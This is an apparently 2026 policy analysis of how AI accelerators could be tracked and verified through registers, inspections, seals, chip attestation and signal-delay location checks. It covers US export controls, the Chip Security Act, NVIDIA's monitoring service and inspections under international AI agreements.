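The test itself would cause few false alarms. If it wrongly rejected 0.1% of genuine servers, testing all 2,107 would produce about two false alarms, and a sample of 58 would have about a 6% chance of producing any. Errors in the register could cause many more. If 2% of entries were wrong, perhaps because a technician had moved servers and forgotten to report it, 69% of 58-server samples would contain at least one mismatch. Mismatches would then often have an innocent explanation, which a dishonest operator could also use.

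All these figures depend on *d*, so somebody should measure it. An agency could hide 20 replicas in a cooperating data centre and send in inspectors who didn't know which servers were replicas. If the inspectors found all 20, the agency could be 95% confident that the procedure catches at least 86% of such replicas, though it might miss better ones.

### What each check leaves open

The next table shows which of the four kinds of bad hardware each of five checks catches. "Caught" means that the check detects a bad unit if the inspector carries it out properly on that unit.

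| Check | Counterfeit | Relabelled | Dummy | Diverted | Not examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Missed if the label looks right | Missed | Missed if it has a real label | Missed | Everything beneath the label |
| Covert mark on the chip package | Caught if each model has its own mark | Caught if each model has its own mark | Caught | Missed | Other parts, and location |
| Seal on the case | Missed if the fake was inside at sealing | Missed if only the outside changed | Caught if it lacks the listed seal | Missed | Contents at sealing, and other ways in |
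| Powered attestation | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Parts without keys, chips that don't start, and location |
| Register match using the chip's own identity | Caught | Caught | Caught as a missing unit | Caught if she visits the right or the wrong site | Unregistered hardware and false entries |

Only the register match affects diversion, and it depends on a reliable reading. If the inspector compares the register with a number on a sticker, the last row is no better than the first.

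An inspector should check the register against the machines in both directions. She can find missing machines by choosing entries from the register and asking to see the hardware they list. She should also choose machines on the floor and look them up in the register, to find any that are unregistered or should be somewhere else.

In the Super Micro case, a register of serial numbers alone might not have helped, because the dummies allegedly carried the stickers too. Switching on a dozen servers chosen at random would probably have exposed them. If 500 of the 2,107 units were dummies, 12 such checks would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one, and if all of them were, the first check would have found one. The servers were supposedly in boxes in warehouses, so the auditors would have needed a bench with power and cooling. Without one, they could have opened a few cases and looked for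 the chips.

The alleged SANDKYAN relabelling is an argument for checking chips at the border. A register would have listed the straw buyers as owners, and the sales would have looked legitimate. But if a customs officer had opened a carton of "generic computer parts" and read a chip's identity from a surviving mark or on a test bench, the register would have shown an NVIDIA accelerator with an American owner and no export entry.

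The manufacturer's sales records for the Gigabyte server in Shanghai already served partly as a register. A fuller register would have given a Malaysian address for the server. An inspector could have visited that address within months of the sale and found the server missing, but the visit would not have revealed that it was in Shanghai. The 30 servers seized in Kuala Lumpur are the easiest case, because officials have them and could look up their last registered owner.

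A register would do least about the counterfeit graphics cards. Gaming cards would probably fall outside it, and their buyers have no inspector.

### When to inspect

If Sun staged the dummies only a day before the Commerce Department's visit, as prosecutors allege, even one day's warning was too much.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, raises the same concern about the bill before Congress. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic" on-site audits as one possible security mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise operators can move incriminating equipment before the auditors come. The word "periodic" allows surprise visits but doesn't require them.

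Surprise inspections are most useful for detecting temporary absences. A server sold to a smuggler will still be missing at the next scheduled visit, unless the operator has a convincing dummy, but one lent out between visits can be back in time. Suppose an inspector rolls a die each month and visits if it lands on six. She would average just two visits a year, but an operator who lent out a server for six months would have only a (5/6)⁶ ≈ 33% chance of avoiding a visit while it was away.

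The choice of servers should also be a surprise. The agency can freeze its copy of the register before giving notice, and the inspector can draw her sample on arrival. She should then go straight to the machines, because an operator with a few hours' warning could bring genuine servers to the selected positions. If a company has several sites close together, inspecting them on the same day prevents it from showing the same servers twice.

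Ansari notes that inspections are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Where visits would be too rare, Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras to watch the chips and joint monitoring of the doors used to move equipment in and out. Remote location checks could also help. *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining them with a central register, which would list the address each measured position should match.

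### Who inspects

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that one auditor was "friendly" and another was away as a buyer's guest. If this is true, the audits would have been weak even with better tests. A manufacturer's own compliance staff also have a conflict of interest, since their employer may lose its best customer if they find a fraud.

Besides having a different employer, an independent inspector should choose the sample, bring the reader and the verifying software, and report to someone who gains nothing from the sale. The operator should not pay for her hotel. Sending inspectors in pairs and rotating them between sites would make bribery harder, although it would cost more and inspectors would know each building less well. The planted replicas would test inspectors as well as equipment, because a team that accepted one as genuine would have to explain why.

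Whoever keeps the register needs some independence too. Drug companies pay for the medicines system and run it with wholesalers and pharmacists, and the Commission reports that these groups have sometimes disagreed over how to use the system's data. The regulation provides for national authorities to see a pack's full history immediately, but in practice they can't do so once the pack has crossed a border, although they can request records. In a chip register, the same gap would affect cross-border shipments, where most of the known smuggling has taken place.

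### Keeping the register private

A complete chip register would show where a country's AI capacity is. Competitors could use it to work out a company's plans, thieves could pick targets, and a foreign military could learn which buildings mattered most. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a general conflict between transparency and security, in which the openness needed to prove compliance may leave a state less secure.

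The medicines system limits the damage by dividing its data. Serial numbers stay in the national databases, while the central hub holds only product information and passes queries on. The regulation also requires each database to protect commercial secrets and to admit only users with a verified identity and role.

A chip register could give most users only a yes or no answer. A second-hand buyer needs to know whether the seller is the registered owner, and a customs officer needs to know whether a chip may leave the country. Neither needs a list of every accelerator the owner has. An inspector does need a list, but only for one site on one day.

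Cryptography could limit how much of the register an inspector sees. At the start of each month, the operator could compute a hash of each entry together with a secret random number, and hand over only the hashes. The inspector would then choose some at random, and the operator would reveal those entries and show her the machines. She could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had changed those entries since the start of the month, and the rest would stay private. She would still learn how many entries there were, unless the operator added blank ones. She would also need the chipmaker's sales records, because sampling the register wouldn't reveal any accelerators the operator had left off it.

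## Use in enforcing export controls

An inspector who can choose her own sample and switch on the servers has better evidence than most export officials do. US export rules rely mainly on licences and on what buyers and sellers report about a shipment. The Commerce Department extended its licence requirements to five more countries in November 2026. Congress is close to passing a law that would require exported AI accelerators to have a way to show that nobody has diverted them.

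### Who needs a licence

The latest changes are in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule took effect on 19 November. Under an executive order, it replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so anyone looking up AI chips needs to search for "SI semiconductors".

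Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced accelerators to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. These embargoed countries include China, and US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials still allow some sales of the older H200 to China case by case, but NVIDIA has stopped making them, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

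The November rule adds these requirements:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.
- Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies from Macau or the embargoed countries.
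- A data centre that starts serving such companies later needs a licence of its own. One that was already serving them has 90 days to get one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.
- Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including indirect owners.

The rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing, which gives their governments a reason to cooperate with inspections.

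The Gigabyte server that Bloomberg found in Shanghai had gone to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The same sale would now need a licence unless the customer was American or had an American parent. An official would therefore review the buyer before the server shipped, but a licence can't show where the server is a year later. The exemption also gives smugglers a reason to pose as American companies, and marks on chips can't be used to check who owns the buyer.

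Marks and seals are no more use for enforcing the remote-access requirement, because they can't show who rents an accelerator over the internet.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also sets out checks for factories that make and package chips that Chinese companies design and have made elsewhere. These factories must presume that certain advanced chips need a licence unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives designers in restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. The chips are again genuine, and the checks are meant to establish who ordered them.

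### The Chip Security Act in Congress

The Chip Security Act would add checks on accelerators after they leave the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In late June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a revised text of the Act to the annual defence bill.

In July, lawmakers sought to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures in the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November, the Speaker of the House said that a consensus on limiting chip exports to China was growing (The Korea Times, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain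 traction*).

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures in the defense bill. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Politico called Scott's decision a "significant endorsement" (quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval needed, and congressional leaders were expected to release the combined bill within days.

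As of 5 December, none of this is law. Negotiators have softened part of the MATCH Act, so the final Chip Security Act may also differ from its June text.

The June text is weaker than the March version in one respect. The March version, which Rehman quotes, would have required exported accelerators to have a security mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires one only "to the extent consistent with" recommendations that the Secretary of Commerce makes to Congress, so a cautious Secretary could limit the requirement by recommending very little.

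The deadlines are also long. The last column of this table assumes that the June text becomes law on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report recommending mechanisms | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required | One year | End of 2027 |
| First assessment of possible improvements | Two years | End of 2028 |
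| Requirement for improved mechanisms, if any | Two years after that assessment | End of 2030 |

Rehman thinks the deadlines are much too long, but points out that the Commerce Department could act sooner. By the end of 2030, data centres may be retiring many of the accelerators they are buying now.

### Four kinds of security mechanism

The June text defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical security. It lists four kinds, and the Commerce Department could require different ones for different regions or companies. The last column of the table is inference.

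| Mechanism | How it works | What authentication could add |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories | Someone checks the products at their approved destination | Identities read from the chips, and seals on cases that nobody should have opened |
| Periodic statements by a company | A US company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, confirms that it can account for every product | Signed reports from running chips to support the statement |
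| Location checks | A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply | A secret key to show which chip replied, and protection for that key |
| Other methods or combinations | The Secretary decides that they give "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the product | Any of the above, including marks that an inspector can read on an unpowered chip |

The "attestations" in the text are statements a company makes about its own stock, not signed reports produced by chips. The company must show that it has continuous and secure control of the products, including their repair and disposal, but it could do this without having any chip authenticate itself.

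The text doesn't mention marks, seals or keys inside chips, and it allows an audit to be a plain inventory. Prosecutors allege that the dummy servers in the Super Micro case were built to pass that kind of check. But the text also requires a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted a product, so the Commerce Department could set a higher standard. It could, for example, require auditors to choose servers at random and read identities from the chips.

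### Records and reports of tampering

The June text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of covered products, including each one's location and current user. The department could demand this information from anyone involved in designing, making, guarding, selling or exporting them. These powers could cover sales between two foreign companies, for which Convergence Analysis had found no US precedent. The department would still have difficulty collecting the information from an uncooperative foreign company.

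The department would not have to keep such a record, and the text doesn't specify how the record should identify a product. A list of server serial numbers would satisfy the wording, even without the public keys and fingerprints that an inspector would need.

The provision on tampering is also optional. The final rule "may include" a duty to tell the bureau when a mechanism fails to confirm that a product is where it should be. The duty would cover evidence that somebody had tried to disable or deceive the mechanism. The department would decide, after public comment, who would have to report.

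Companies would get a reasonable time to check or repair a mechanism before reporting a failure. They would need this time because networks go down and healthy chips sometimes fail electronic checks. But the delay would also give an operator that had tampered with a server time to prepare an explanation. A seal would help by preserving evidence of an opening until an inspector arrives. Without a seal or sensor, an operator may have no evidence of tampering to report.

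The later assessments could lead to stronger protection. The Secretary would have to examine methods of preventing tampering, including whether they affect a chip's performance or create new weaknesses, and estimate the cost of defeating them at scale. Scale matters because one compromised accelerator is a far smaller problem than a cheap method that works on 10,000.

### Limits on what the law could require

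Under the June text, the section does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence that disables a chip outside an approved area, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Location checks would therefore have to work with the keys and circuits that accelerators already contain.

The restriction on hardware changes applies only to location checks, so it would not rule out seals on server cases or readings of a chip package's natural texture. A new authentication chip like SHIELD's dielet might also be allowed, provided its purpose was identification. But someone would have to persuade the Commerce Department that adding the chip was worth the trouble, and chipmakers would surely argue that it wasn't.

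The text excludes products not designed or marketed for data centres, so it would do nothing about counterfeit gaming cards. It also excludes manufacturers that don't design the chips they make, so responsibility for a mechanism would fall on a designer such as NVIDIA instead of a manufacturer such as TSMC, even though manufacturing is a good time to enrol a chip.

A more serious gap is that the requirements would not apply to accelerators inside the United States, which would help straw buyers like those alleged in Operation Gatekeeper. An accelerator sold for use in Texas would need no mechanism, and if smugglers then exported it as a generic computer part, no honest exporter would have had a chance to add one. NVIDIA could narrow this gap by providing the same software for every accelerator, but a smuggler would have no reason to run it.

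Accelerators already abroad are another problem. The requirement applies when a company exports, re-exports or transfers a product, so it would apparently not cover an accelerator that reached Malaysia in 2025 and stays with the same owner.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Suppose the trusted server for a location check is in Singapore and the accelerator should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a direct round trip takes about 3 milliseconds. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so even a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum would need 25 milliseconds to get there and back. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore could not have come from Shanghai.

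A slow reply shows much less about an accelerator's location than a fast one. The accelerator might be far away, or its message might have taken an indirect route or passed through a busy network. Repeating the check and using the fastest reply helps, because congestion can only add time. Trusted servers in several cities can narrow the area further.

The chip also takes time to sign its reply. If signing took 20 milliseconds, it would add 3,000 kilometres to the greatest possible distance. The checker can subtract a standard signing time, but this is safe only if nobody can produce a valid signature faster.

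Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an estimate that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to reliably distinguish Singapore from the nearby Malaysian city of Johor Bahru or show that someone had moved a server to a neighbouring warehouse.

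Timing a reply measures the distance to whichever device sent it. Suppose an operator should have 100 accelerators in Kuala Lumpur but has sent 99 of them to China. If replies didn't prove which chip sent them, the remaining accelerator could answer for all 100, and every measurement would look right. If each accelerator has to sign a fresh challenge with its own key, only the one still in Kuala Lumpur can reply correctly from there. The others must reply from too far away or not at all. This works only as long as nobody extracts the keys from the chips.

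A chip that doesn't reply could be anywhere. If 1% of 100,000 accelerators were offline for ordinary reasons on a typical day, 500 stolen ones would not immediately stand out from those 1,000. Records of how long each chip has gone without replying would help, since most repaired machines return within days or weeks. The checker could then send someone to ask to see the chips that still haven't replied and compare any broken ones with their recorded fingerprints.

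### NVIDIA's tracking software

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced a wider compliance programme to improve oversight of how its technology is sold, deployed and accessed. NVIDIA will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring service (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It is also creating a national security and global intelligence team, and plans to apply the new remote-access rules to GPU servers worldwide.

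Fleet Intelligence checks the identity and location of GPUs, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence assesses location from server data and signal delays and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Faisal adds that the US government could use the tracking in audits.

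NVIDIA had earlier reportedly made joining a monitoring programme a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA has given no start date for the wider requirement.

This is a substantial change from a service that owners could ignore. NVIDIA can compare the GPUs that report with the GPUs it sold. If a neocloud bought 10,000 and only 7,000 had ever reported, NVIDIA would know which 3,000 to ask about. But it would be investigating its own customer, so an export agency should see the comparison too.

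Coverage is still small. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would be 2% of a world total of 5 million, and the November requirement applies to neoclouds, not to every company that buys a server. The service also lacks attestation for Hopper GPUs, such as the H100s and H200s in Operation Gatekeeper. Unless these GPUs use confidential computing, NVIDIA has weaker evidence of which one is reporting.

NVIDIA had apparently considered tracking practical before it made the announcement. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November report by MIT Technology Review, the company privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking requirements in his Chip Security Act were technically doable. This is one side's account of a private conversation, but NVIDIA's own software now supports it. The Semiconductor Industry Association's March warning about "potentially infeasible" mechanisms is therefore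 hard to defend for basic location checks. It is more persuasive for tamper-proof enclosures, since nobody has published tests of one around a working accelerator.

### Smuggling and easier sales

Supporters of the Act want better evidence of where exported accelerators go. Faisal reports that at the Senate hearing on 3 December, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with its chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the hearing that any exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". A tag alone would not show this, because it identifies a chip but does not locate it.

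Smugglers could avoid location checks by buying accelerators inside the United States or leaving them disconnected, which is a fair objection to relying on those checks alone. But a missing accelerator would be noticed much sooner if its owner had to account for it regularly. In the Gigabyte case, about a year passed between the sale and the discovery in Shanghai.

Supporters also hope for easier sales to trusted buyers. The June text calls for the Secretary to recommend where export controls could become more flexible for products with security mechanisms. Deliveries to a Malaysian cloud company without an American parent now require a licence. If the company could regularly prove that its accelerators were still in Malaysia, the Commerce Department might approve its orders faster or drop the licence requirement. For an honest buyer, that could outweigh the inconvenience of being checked.

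The text only requires the Secretary to make recommendations, though, so a buyer could accept the monitoring and still wait just as long for a licence.

### What the checks would cost

Opponents worry about cost, and the June text requires the Commerce Department to estimate it. The cost per unit looks small next to the price of an accelerator. If each of the $400,000 servers seized in Malaysia held eight accelerators, the price would work out to $50,000 per accelerator, including its share of the rest of the server.

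| Measure | Basis for the figure | Cost per accelerator | Share of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio tag | Published price range | A few cents to a few dollars | About 0.01% or less |
| DNA mark | $50,000 set-up spread over 10,000 units | $5 | 0.01% |
| Location checks | Illustration: 50 servers at $20,000 a year, shared by a million accelerators | $1 a year | 0.002% |
| On-site check | Illustration: half an hour at $100 an hour, plus $5,000 travel shared by 58 servers | $17 per visit | 0.03% |
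| Secure enclosure | Petrie and Aarne's rough guess at a tolerable increase, not a price | $500 to $1,000 | 1% to 2% |

These figures leave out engineering work and laboratory tests of samples, and the figure for the DNA mark includes only the equipment for applying it. Even if the true costs were ten times higher, everything except the enclosure would come to well under 1%.

Delay could cost more than the checks. An accelerator that loses its $50,000 value evenly over four years loses about $240 a week. If a false alarm held up a shipment for a week, the loss would be more than the cost of a tag, a mark and an on-site visit combined. The industry's best argument about cost is therefore probably about the reliability of the checks and the speed of official decisions, not the price of parts. Supporters can answer that licences also cause delays, which good evidence of location might shorten.

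### Security and trust abroad

Any extra software on a server could contain a flaw that lets an intruder in, and the tracking records would be as sensitive as a chip register. The June text partly addresses these concerns. It doesn't direct the Secretary to require anything that would meaningfully weaken a product's cybersecurity, and it prioritizes security and confidentiality when the Secretary considers stronger mechanisms.

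A location check also needs little information. The chip has to return a signed number quickly, but it doesn't need to reveal the customer's data or the model it is running. Fleet Intelligence collects more because it is mainly meant to help owners monitor their GPUs. A separate, smaller program for export checks would be easier for outsiders to inspect.

Foreign customers may still dislike buying hardware that reports to an American company. Chow reports that Beijing denounced the three chip measures in July as a threat to global supply chains. China has also accused NVIDIA of putting backdoors in its chips. Friendly governments might worry that a location check could later be used to switch off their data centres. If buyers turned to foreign chips without such checks, the United States would lose the sales and the information.

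Under the June text, the Secretary would compare American and foreign chips every year and could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if existing export powers could not deal with the foreign chips. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative explanation. Supporters might reasonably fear that companies would use the waiver to escape the law, although meeting all three conditions would not be easy.

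Marks and seals could reassure some of these buyers, because a seal can't transmit data or switch off a server, and a buyer can examine one before agreeing to it. But somebody has to visit the data centre to check the seal, and a government that distrusts American software may also object to American inspectors.

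## Use in verifying international agreements

Under export controls, the US government makes the rules and an American company makes most of the chips. An agreement between rival states would instead require each to inspect the other's data centres. If the United States and China each promised not to train AI models above a certain size, for example, American inspectors would have to check Chinese data centres, some with NVIDIA chips and some with chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Each state would be trying to prove that it was keeping its promise while looking for signs that the other was not.

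Four publications describe in some detail how inspectors might check such an agreement: Ansari's April 2026 review, the 2025 report on six layers of verification by Baker and colleagues, the 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California. All four propose combining authentication with other checks, but they differ on how far anyone can trust a chip.

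### A state as the suspect

A company that breaks an export licence has to deceive customs officers, but a state can give them orders. A state can also make a chipmaker sign certificates for chips that don't exist, or give a government laboratory a year to practise opening seals. Cankaya assumes this worst case, in which a government and all its companies collude. He assumes the same of the inspecting side, which might use its equipment to steal the other side's AI models, so the inspected state also needs protection from the inspectors.

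Even so, a state that cheats will usually want to hide it, since it could otherwise just leave the agreement. The risk of detection can therefore deter cheating.

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four parts. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the part that inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in three parts but only 20% in the fourth, that state would face about a 20% chance of being caught. The right-hand column of this table is inference.

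| What inspectors must establish | What authentication contributes |
|---|---|
| The declared computing happened as described | Shows which chip signed a record of the work |
| The declared computing obeyed the rules | Nothing |
| Declared chips did no undeclared work | Shows that the chips are present and unmodified |
| No undeclared clusters exist | Can show that a declared chip has gone missing |

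If inspectors know that the 10,000 accelerators in a building are the same ones that were there at the last inspection, and that nobody has altered them, they can calculate how much computing the building could have done. They need other instruments to find out what it did, because a genuine accelerator in an unopened case can be used to train a forbidden model or to forecast the weather.

Harack and colleagues describe "liveness pings" for the time between visits. Each device answers a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, so an operator would have little time to alter a chip unnoticed. As with location checks, this works only if the operator has no copy of the key. If inspectors visit only occasionally, a cheaper method may be enough, such as gluing glitter to each chip and photographing the pattern.

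Most tamper-evident measures have no effect on the inspected state's security. A seal on a server, for example, reveals nothing about the model inside, so seals could be easier to negotiate than monitors that read data.

### China's accusation against NVIDIA

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and claims that American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence with the summons.

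NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that backdoors or kill switches would be a gift to hackers.

The denial may well be true, but NVIDIA would find it very hard to prove to a suspicious government. The features that make an H20 trustworthy to an American official can worry a Chinese one. NVIDIA loads the chip's key, signs its firmware and can revoke its certificate, so a company under American law decides which of China's chips count as genuine and what software they will accept. NVIDIA's requirement, announced in November 2026, that foreign neoclouds run its monitoring service is unlikely to have eased that worry, even though a monitoring program that customers know about is not a backdoor.

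In an agreement between states, China would have a further reason for doubt, because American data centres would be inspected too. If the US government could make NVIDIA sign certificates for decoys, 1,000 cheap devices could pass Chinese inspection as genuine accelerators while the real ones were used elsewhere. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei's chips. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing features, but a valid Huawei signature would prove little to someone who thought Beijing controlled the signing key.

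Authentication is also harder to accept when the same hardware can enforce rules. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote disablement because it would give a few chip-producing states power over the importers' infrastructure, and he notes that the IAEA cannot shut down reactors remotely.

### Looking inside a finished chip

Inspecting the inside of a chip could settle a dispute about whether it has a backdoor, but Harack and colleagues know of no way to do this without destroying the chip. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors spread across dozens of layers, so a laboratory would have to photograph one layer under a scanning microscope, remove it and photograph the next. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding nothing wrong with dozens of chips would not show that the rest are free of backdoors.

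Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. Chipmakers already take chips apart to investigate failures and settle patent disputes. A laboratory could photograph a chip's layout, compare it with the one the designer disclosed, and then check that this layout matches the claimed circuit and that the circuit has no backdoor. It could limit the work to the part that handles security, but it would then have to confirm that this part controls the rest of the chip, since a dishonest designer could include a perfect security circuit as a decoy.

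One proposed way to save time is to take many copies of a chip and examine a different layer of each. This works well for finding a backdoor that is in every copy, but poorly for finding one that is in only a few. If someone had altered one chip in 100, in just one of 100 layers, the laboratory would have to pick both an altered chip and the right layer, and would need about 30,000 chips for a 95% chance of doing so.

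Inspection under a microscope might miss some alterations. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a circuit by changing only the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. Because they added no components and left the layout unchanged, such sabotage is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. He adds that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

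### Destroying a random sample

Examination destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. The calculation is the same as for dummy servers. The table below assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it opens. The costs are based on the price of $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues cite, and exclude laboratory work.

| Share of chips altered | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance | Value of those chips |
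|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |

For a large stock, these sample sizes hardly depend on the total number of chips. Destroying 2,995 chips would be a heavy loss for a country with 10,000 accelerators but a small expense for one with a million. The inspecting side would have to choose the chips itself, after delivery, so that nobody could bias the sample towards clean ones.

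Sampling should work best against sabotage at the design, manufacturing or packaging stage, which Ansari considers the most serious attack for a state adversary. Such sabotage would put a backdoor in every chip in a production run, so any chip sampled from that run would contain it, although the laboratory might not recognise it.

Inspecting a sample of chips works worst when a single altered chip is enough to defeat the agreement's purpose. Harack and colleagues give the example of a trusted group of accelerators that share unencrypted data, where one modified device could leak the whole group's data. If the sample missed that device, inspectors would be wrongly reassured. For a rule about the total amount of computing, by contrast, one bad chip in 10,000 would hardly matter.

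### Enrolment by both sides

Destructive sampling can test a chip's design, but the surviving chips still need identities that both governments accept. If NVIDIA alone enrols them, Chinese inspectors have to trust NVIDIA's records. Joint enrolment, in which both sides make the record, would reduce that dependence. Baker et al. and Harack et al. propose several of the necessary pieces, and the procedure below combines them with fingerprints and seals used in other fields.

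1. The inspecting government chooses chips at random from a delivery, and a laboratory takes them apart.
2. Each government uses its own equipment to record the public key and package fingerprint of every remaining chip.
3. The two governments jointly work out which firmware measurements an approved chip should report.
4. Inspectors watch technicians install the chips, then seal the cases. Each government keeps a copy of the record.

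The third step replaces the list of reference values that the maker would normally publish. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides simulate an approved start-up on hardware that keeps the inspected state's code private, and record the resulting hashes. Both sides would have to trust that hardware, so this only reduces the problem. They also suggest revoking the designer's authority to approve firmware and giving it to the verifier. That would remove one of Beijing's worries about NVIDIA, although the inspected state might be just as uneasy about the verifier.

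Keys are harder to deal with because liveness pings need a key that nobody has copied. Harack and colleagues think joint checks of the supply chain and installation in front of inspectors could help establish that no copy exists, but inspectors at the data centre arrive too late to see what happened to a key in the factory.

Package fingerprints could be more useful for verifying international agreements than for enforcing export controls, because each government can photograph a package with its own camera and later compare the images with its own software, without asking the maker for anything. A match would show that the package was the same one, but would not reveal a backdoor it had from the start.

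Countries could go further by making the chips together. Harack and colleagues consider this realistic for simple verification devices, which older factories can produce. They expect intense resistance to joint supervision of leading AI chip production, because it could reveal the trade secrets of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC.

### How far to trust the chip

Of the four publications, Ansari's gives the chip the largest role. He thinks a multilateral treaty would most need meters that count operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches. He asks only that these be tamper-evident, as in nuclear safeguards, rather than tamper-proof. Inspectors might find traces of an attack by examining the hardware, cutting open sample chips or noticing contradictions in a register.

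Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms such a treaty needs most are the least mature. Inspectors could visit data centres now, but the meters, proofs and off-switches all still need research. He based the ratings on his own reading of published work, without a panel of experts, and acknowledges that secret work may be further ahead.

He also gives reasons not to rely too heavily on the nuclear comparison. Chips aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders won't detect them. The IAEA works with the consent of its members, and nuclear safeguards took decades to build.

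Baker and colleagues doubt that AI chips' own security features can be trusted enough for verification, judging that those in current and next-generation chips "appear unlikely to be robust". Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Hardware security academics told the team that companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Chipmakers also have a commercial reason to put speed before security. The team accepts that existing features might prove secure enough.

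They propose treating those features as one of six largely independent layers of verification. Two others use separate equipment: network taps that copy data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These three need little new technology, and large AI projects involve many people who might talk. For example, OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors. However, a government could still give a secret project to a small, loyal group.

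Harack and colleagues propose mutual verification of hardware, in which both sides would inspect the equipment in a data centre and then monitor it continuously. Inspectors would return for repairs, random checks and challenge inspections. The data centre would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that can later be used to check that data has not been changed, without revealing the data. These could come from the confidential computing features of existing chips or from new network equipment. The inspected state would later submit some of the data to a neutral data centre, built and guarded by both sides, which would check it and release only the result.

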